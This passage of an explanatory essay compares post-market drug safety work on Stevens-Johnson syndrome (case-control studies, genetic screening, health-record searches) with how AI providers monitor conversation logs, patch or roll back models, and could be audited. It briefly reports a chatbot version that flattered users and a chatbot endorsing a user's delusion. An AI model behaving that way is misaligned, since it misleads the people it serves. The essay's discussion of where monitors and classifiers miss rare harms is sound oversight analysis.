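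However, the delays do not measure how long reporting takes. Only 38 of the 63 labels mentioned SJS/TEN for the first time during the study. The other 25 already mentioned it, and 16 of the 63 changes moved a known reaction to a more prominent section. One article prompted a review of the contrast agents that patients receive before scans, and that review led to six of the changes. The delays are also counted from approval, when hardly anyone has taken the drug, and not from the first case. The median delay for changes prompted by case reports was 11 years.

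Changes seem to come sooner for newer drugs. Of the 24 changes to drugs for cancer or the immune system, 79% came within ten years of approval. But many of these drugs are recent, and a study that ended in 2020 could not have included a change made 15 years after a drug's approval in 2012.

Case reports do lead to warnings, but probably slowly, and how slowly is unclear. The time from the first good report to the new label would measure the delay better. Studies of label changes cannot show how many drugs cause SJS/TEN but still carry no warning.

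The FDA can act on very little evidence when the harm is as distinctive as SJS/TEN. In *Postmarket Assessment for Drugs and Biologics Used in Dermatology*, Reyes, Kortepeter and Muñoz (2022) of the FDA write that a single well-documented case can establish that a drug causes the condition. In practice, a safety team collects all the cases it can find in the FDA's database and in journals, and may ask whoever reported a case for missing details before judging the cause.

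If the team concludes that the drug is responsible, the FDA can require a new label, warn the public, order the company to study the risk, or impose a safety programme on anyone who prescribes it. Warnings vary in strength. The label of the prostate cancer drug apalutamide lists SJS/TEN among reactions reported after approval, with a note that their frequency is uncertain. Lamotrigine has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, which lists the risk of serious rashes (including SJS) as 0.8% in children and 0.3% in adults who take it alongside another epilepsy drug.

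### Measuring the risk with case-control studies

Researchers cannot follow millions of new users of every suspected drug, so they start with people who already have the disease. A case-control study compares the drugs these patients took with the drugs similar people without the disease took. If recent use of a drug is much more common among the patients, the drug is probably dangerous.

The first large study of this kind ran in France, Germany, Italy and Portugal. *Medication use and the risk of Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis* (Roujeau, Kelly and colleagues, 1995) compared 245 patients who had either condition with 1,147 people in hospital for other reasons. The relative risk was 172 for co-trimoxazole and related antibiotics. In the first two months of treatment, it was 90 for carbamazepine and 52 for allopurinol. The muscle relaxant chlormezanone had a relative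 risk of 62, and its manufacturer withdrew it the following year.

EuroSCAR ran from 1997 to 2001 in a hospital network covering over 100 million people in six countries. For each patient, the researchers recruited three controls of the same age and sex from the same region who were in hospital with a sudden illness or injury, such as appendicitis or a fracture. Trained staff interviewed patients and controls about the medicines they had taken. As in the German registry, dermatologists confirmed each diagnosis without knowing which drugs the patient had used. The final comparison covered 379 patients and 1,505 controls. The table gives Mockenhaupt's figures for people who had started a drug in the previous eight weeks.

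| Drug | Patients who had recently started it | Controls who had recently started it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allopurinol | 56 | 1 | 261 |
| Carbamazepine | 29 | 0 | More than 32 |
| Nevirapine | 20 | 0 | More than 22 |
| Lamotrigine | 14 | 0 | More than 14 |
| Oxicam painkillers | 11 | 3 | 15 |

The odds ratio for allopurinol is (56/323) / (1/1,504) = 261. It is very imprecise because only one control was exposed, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 36. For drugs that no control had recently started, the ratio has no upper limit, so the researchers could give only a minimum.

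These results depended heavily on how long people had been taking the drug. If the researchers had counted everyone on allopurinol, including long-term users, its relative risk would have been 11. For long-term users alone, after adjustment for other drugs, it was 0.9, which means no increase in risk.

The study also found that raising the dose of lamotrigine or nevirapine slowly did not prevent SJS/TEN, although the drugs' makers had claimed it would prevent such reactions. The 1995 study had linked valproate to the disease, but in the newer study its relative risk fell from 9.4 to 2.0 after adjustment, a figure that could easily be due to chance. Other results are harder to interpret. *Stevens–Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis*, the EuroSCAR team's 2008 paper, reports a relative risk of 20 for the painkiller tramadol, but, as with ibuprofen, people may take it for early symptoms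 of the disease. In the 1995 study, paracetamol had a relative risk of 0.6 in France and 9.3 in the other three countries, a difference that is hard to explain by the drug's effects alone.

A case-control study does not directly measure how many users a drug will harm. Roujeau and colleagues found allopurinol dangerous, but estimated that no drug caused more than five extra cases per million users per week, or at most 40 per million over eight weeks. A study of Clalit's patients in Israel also found allopurinol dangerous, but its figure was much higher, at 110 per million new users.

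These studies are also poor at confirming the risks of a new drug. Suppose one person in 10,000 has recently started it, and it multiplies the risk of SJS/TEN by 20. A study the size of EuroSCAR would include, on average, 0.76 patients who had taken it and 0.15 controls. Even with a network covering 100 million people, researchers would probably learn nothing about the drug. The EuroSCAR results also appeared seven years after the last patient joined, so a regulator who waited for them would have left many patients without a warning.

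The RegiSCAR registry has collected cases from the same six countries since 2003, and Taiwan, Spain, South Africa and the United Kingdom joined later. It follows patients after they leave hospital and stores blood samples, which helped researchers check whether a discovery about carbamazepine in Taiwan also held in Europe.

### How carbamazepine reactions became preventable

Chung and colleagues reported in *Medical genetics* (2004) that Han Chinese patients with SJS from carbamazepine shared a variant of an immune system gene, HLA-B\*15:02. According to the genetics database entry *STEVENS-JOHNSON SYNDROME, SUSCEPTIBILITY TO, INCLUDED*, all 44 patients had the variant, compared with 3% of 101 people who had taken the drug for at least three months without trouble and 8.6% of 93 people from the general population.

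The finding did not apply everywhere. *A marker for Stevens-Johnson syndrome* (2006) describes 12 European cases from RegiSCAR. Only four of the patients had the variant, and all four had Asian ancestry. In most Europeans, a negative test for this variant is little help in judging the danger from carbamazepine.

In December 2007, manufacturers agreed with the FDA to recommend the test for patients with Asian ancestry and to move the skin warning into the label's boxed warning. An FDA consumer notice (2007) estimated the risk at one to six per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations and about ten times as high in some Asian countries. Hong Kong introduced routine testing in all public hospitals and clinics in September 2008, according to *Real-World Efficiency of Pharmacogenetic Screening for Carbamazepine-Induced Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions*.

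Both acted before a large trial had shown that testing prevents the disease. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2011) provided that evidence in *Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B\*1502 screening in Taiwan*. At 23 hospitals, they recruited 4,877 people who had never taken carbamazepine. They told the 7.7% with the variant to avoid the drug and advised the others to take it, then telephoned all the participants weekly for two months to ask about symptoms.

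None of the people who took the drug developed SJS/TEN. In earlier years, about 0.23% of new users in Taiwan had developed it. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives the number treated as 4,120. At the earlier rate, about 9.5 cases (0.0023 × 4,120) would have been expected without testing. If that estimate is right, the chance of seeing none is e^(−9.5), which is less than one in 10,000.

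The trial's main weakness is that it relied on a comparison with earlier years, and doctors might have become more careful since then. A randomised trial would have avoided this problem, but the researchers would have had to give carbamazepine to people they believed to be in danger. The trial was possible only because the reaction was fairly common in Taiwan, at one in 435 new users. If the risk had been one in a million, there would almost certainly have been no cases among 4,120 people, with or without the test.

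A positive test predicts the reaction poorly. If 0.23% of new users develop the reaction and all of them are among the 7.7% with the variant, about 3% of people who test positive would develop it on the drug. The other 97% give up a drug they could have taken safely. That is acceptable because other drugs exist and SJS/TEN is so dangerous. Galloway and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors must test 461 Asian patients to prevent one case.

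Experience in Singapore suggests that testing also works outside a trial. The government recommended it for new patients of Asian ancestry in April 2013 and paid 75% of the cost for subsidised patients. Sung, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Usage Pattern of Carbamazepine and Associated Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions in Singapore*, counted 50 reports of SJS/TEN with carbamazepine in the five years before the recommendation and four in the five years after it. The number of new users fell by only 31% between 2013 and 2017, which alone would have reduced the reports to about 35. Doctors might also have reported a smaller share of cases, but a drop in reporting large enough to explain the rest of the decline seems unlikely just after a government letter about this reaction.

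Hong Kong's policy was less successful. Cases caused by carbamazepine fell to zero, but cases caused by phenytoin rose, so the total for epilepsy drugs did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Doctors seem to have moved some high-risk patients to phenytoin, which can also cause SJS/TEN in people with the variant. Singapore's letter had warned against both drugs, and phenytoin reports there fell from 24 to 14. A regulator who counted only carbamazepine cases would have judged the Hong Kong policy a complete success. A regulator who monitored only one chatbot could make the same mistake, because if that chatbot starts refusing to discuss a dangerous subject, its users may take their questions to another that handles them worse.

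By April 2026, British specialists were recommending a test for every new carbamazepine patient regardless of ancestry, partly because patients may not know or disclose their ancestry. The test also covers two other variants, one of which is more common in Europeans. Galloway and colleagues cite an estimate that testing for that variant in northern Europe would prevent one severe reaction per 3,667 tests. When a harm is rarer, a preventive measure must affect more people to stop each case.

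### Searching health records

Active surveillance searches existing records for cases instead of relying on people to report them. The FDA's main tool for this is Sentinel, which uses insurance claims and other electronic health data. It began as a pilot after a 2007 law and became a full system in 2014. According to a Sentinel Initiative presentation, the system is still adding data for 128.7 million people, more than a third of the US population.

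Sentinel has detected harms that are not obvious to doctors. According to Reyes and colleagues, one study of the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide found about one extra case of a common skin cancer per 16,000 patients per year, and the FDA added this to the label. A doctor would have little reason to blame a blood pressure pill for skin cancer, but the increase was visible in data from a huge number of users.

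SJS/TEN is harder to detect in Sentinel. In the earlier example, a drug causes 2.3 cases per million users. If a million Americans take it, Sentinel will include about 380,000 of them, with an average of 0.9 cases among them. Even a perfect search of every record would usually find one case or none. Sentinel would be a real improvement over spontaneous reporting only after ten million people had taken the drug. It would then contain nearly nine cases, compared with 2.3 spontaneous reports if one case in ten were reported.

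The search will be imperfect because hospitals often record the diagnosis wrongly. In the Clalit study, about half of the patients found by an electronic search did not have the disease. Fukasawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an electronic medical record-based algorithm*, tried to write better search rules using the records of a Japanese university hospital. The dermatology department had seen only 13 patients with SJS/TEN, compared with 1,472 with diagnoses that doctors could confuse with it. Rules built on 13 patients may not work well elsewhere.

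Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's standard analyses insufficient for more than half of the safety concerns it considered, mainly because insurance claims lack the necessary detail. In such cases, the FDA can require the company to do a study. Records are therefore most useful for checking a suspicion raised by a case report, if enough people have taken the drug.

### Searching AI conversation logs

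An AI provider's logs are better than Sentinel in one way, because they contain almost every conversation rather than just billing codes. Providers already search them with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI used such a search to estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. When a harm is rare, searching more conversations does not solve the problem of false alarms, because they increase at the same rate as true cases.

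Suppose one conversation in a million contains a certain serious harm, and a classifier correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity). In a million conversations, it will wrongly flag about 1,000. Even if it also catches the one real case, about 99.9% of its flags will be false.

At a billion conversations a week, there would be 1,000 real cases and a million false alarms. If a trained reviewer needed five minutes for each, the provider would need about 2,100 people working full time. A classifier with 99.9999% specificity would produce only one false alarm for each real case, but someone would have to read millions of harmless conversations to establish that it was that specific.

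A second check is more practical. If a different classifier re-examined the 1,000 false alarms raised for every real case and wrongly accepted one in 1,000, about one would remain. This works only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both may well misclassify the same novel about suicide or the same dark joke. If the second classifier wrongly accepted 10% of the first one's false alarms, 100 would remain.

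The provider can also search only where the harm is likely, much as doctors in Singapore test only people about to start carbamazepine. If every real case occurred among the 1,500 conversations per million in which someone mentioned suicidal thoughts, the original classifier would raise 1.5 false alarms for each real case instead of 1,000. The actual ratio would be worse, because harmless conversations about suicide resemble harmful ones more than conversations about recipes do. The provider would also miss any harm in other conversations.

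A provider can't reliably tell from the number of alarms whether a rare harm is increasing. If the real cases doubled from one to two per million, the alarms would rise from about 1,001 to 1,002. But if the classifier's specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.89%, perhaps because students had started discussing a new novel, the alarms would rise by about 100. The provider therefore needs to confirm individual cases before it can draw conclusions about the trend.

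Classifiers are also limited because somebody must decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, is meant to reveal unexpected patterns without staff reading private conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. Clio then removes groups with too few people or conversations and checks for any remaining private information.

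That protection also filters out rare harms. If a group must include at least 100 people, a one-in-a-million problem would not appear as a separate group until Clio had processed about 100 million conversations. In a smaller sample, the few cases would be dropped or merged into a larger group such as "health advice". Clio is therefore better suited to finding common but unexpected misuse than to finding the first four cases of a rare, severe harm.

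Newer searches have similar limits. In the sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, a harm that occurred once per million conversations would have appeared only once or twice. OpenAI's search for users who respond as if something had gone wrong can reveal faults no one had thought of, but a user whose delusion the chatbot has endorsed is unlikely to complain.

A search may work best if it starts with a person's report rather than a classifier. When a relative or doctor reports one convincing case, the AI provider can look for conversations that closely resemble it. Drug regulators use Sentinel and other records this way, and the narrower search makes false alarms more manageable.

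### Correcting the product

Once a provider has confirmed a fault, it has remedies that drug companies lack. These depend mainly on whether the model runs on the provider's own computers (a hosted model) or on the user's. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the model.

| Aim | Drug | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
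|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people | New label, letter to doctors | Notice in the app | Notice on the download page, which existing users may never see |
| Reduce the risk | Genetic test, limits on who may take it | Patch to the model, its instructions or its filters; age limits | Corrected version, which users can ignore |
| Stop the use | Withdrawal from sale, recall of remaining packs | Return to an earlier version (rollback), or shutdown | Removal from the developer's site, with existing copies still working |

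A drug label works only if doctors read it and change what they prescribe. Even with an official policy, at most 26.4% of patients in Hong Kong and Taiwan had the genetic test before starting carbamazepine, according to figures cited by Sung and colleagues. A patch to a hosted model reaches every user, whether or not anyone reads about it. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o about a week after releasing it. But that fault was common and easy to see, and a quick fix is of little use until someone knows about the harm.

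Patching a model quickly also has risks. A patch that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide might prevent a few harmful replies but leave many more people without a useful one. Changing a drug's label is slow but does not alter the drug, whereas every patch to a model creates a slightly different product, which may have new faults.

Corrective action is harder for downloaded models than for drugs. A recalled medicine eventually runs out or expires, but people can copy a model's weights indefinitely. The developer usually has no logs of how people use those copies, so it may not learn of the harm. Companies that run the model for their own customers could switch to a corrected version, and websites could stop distributing the old one, but neither step would affect somebody running the old version on a private computer. For these models, testing before release has to prevent much of the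 harm that reporting and withdrawal prevent for drugs.

### Checking a provider's findings

Researchers and regulators confirmed the carbamazepine risk and its remedy without having to rely on the manufacturer. Researchers in Taiwan ran the trial with patients from hospitals and money from a public science council and a drug relief foundation. Singapore's regulator combined doctors' reports with national sales figures, prescription records and test counts from four laboratories. An AI provider, by contrast, may itself define the harm, build the classifier, count the cases, make the correction and report that it worked.

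An outside auditor could check some of this without reading everyone's conversations. They could review a sample of the alarms to estimate how many were real. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. If it missed half the cases of a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations, the auditor would have to read about two million unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

Planted tests would take less work. The auditor could write 300 realistic harmful conversations, mix them with ordinary ones and see which the classifier flagged. If it flagged all 300, the auditor could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses less than about 1% of similar conversations. Real cases might still differ from the planted ones. To check a correction, experts could compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, as EuroSCAR's dermatologists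 judged cases without knowing which drugs the patients had taken.

Such tests can verify what a model writes, but not whether fewer people are harmed. Measuring that would require comparing the provider's logs with hospital or coroners' records while protecting privacy. A single hospital would almost never see enough cases of a harm as rare as SJS/TEN, so the comparison would have to be national or international.

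Existing law gives outsiders only part of the access they would need. The EU's AI Office can request information. Illinois will require audits, but they do not have to test whether a company's classifiers find injured users. The FDA's power to order studies may be a better model. The drug company pays for the study and often runs it, but the FDA decides what question the study must answer and by when. An AI regulator with the same power could choose the definition of harm, the sample and the auditor, while letting the provider keep its logs.
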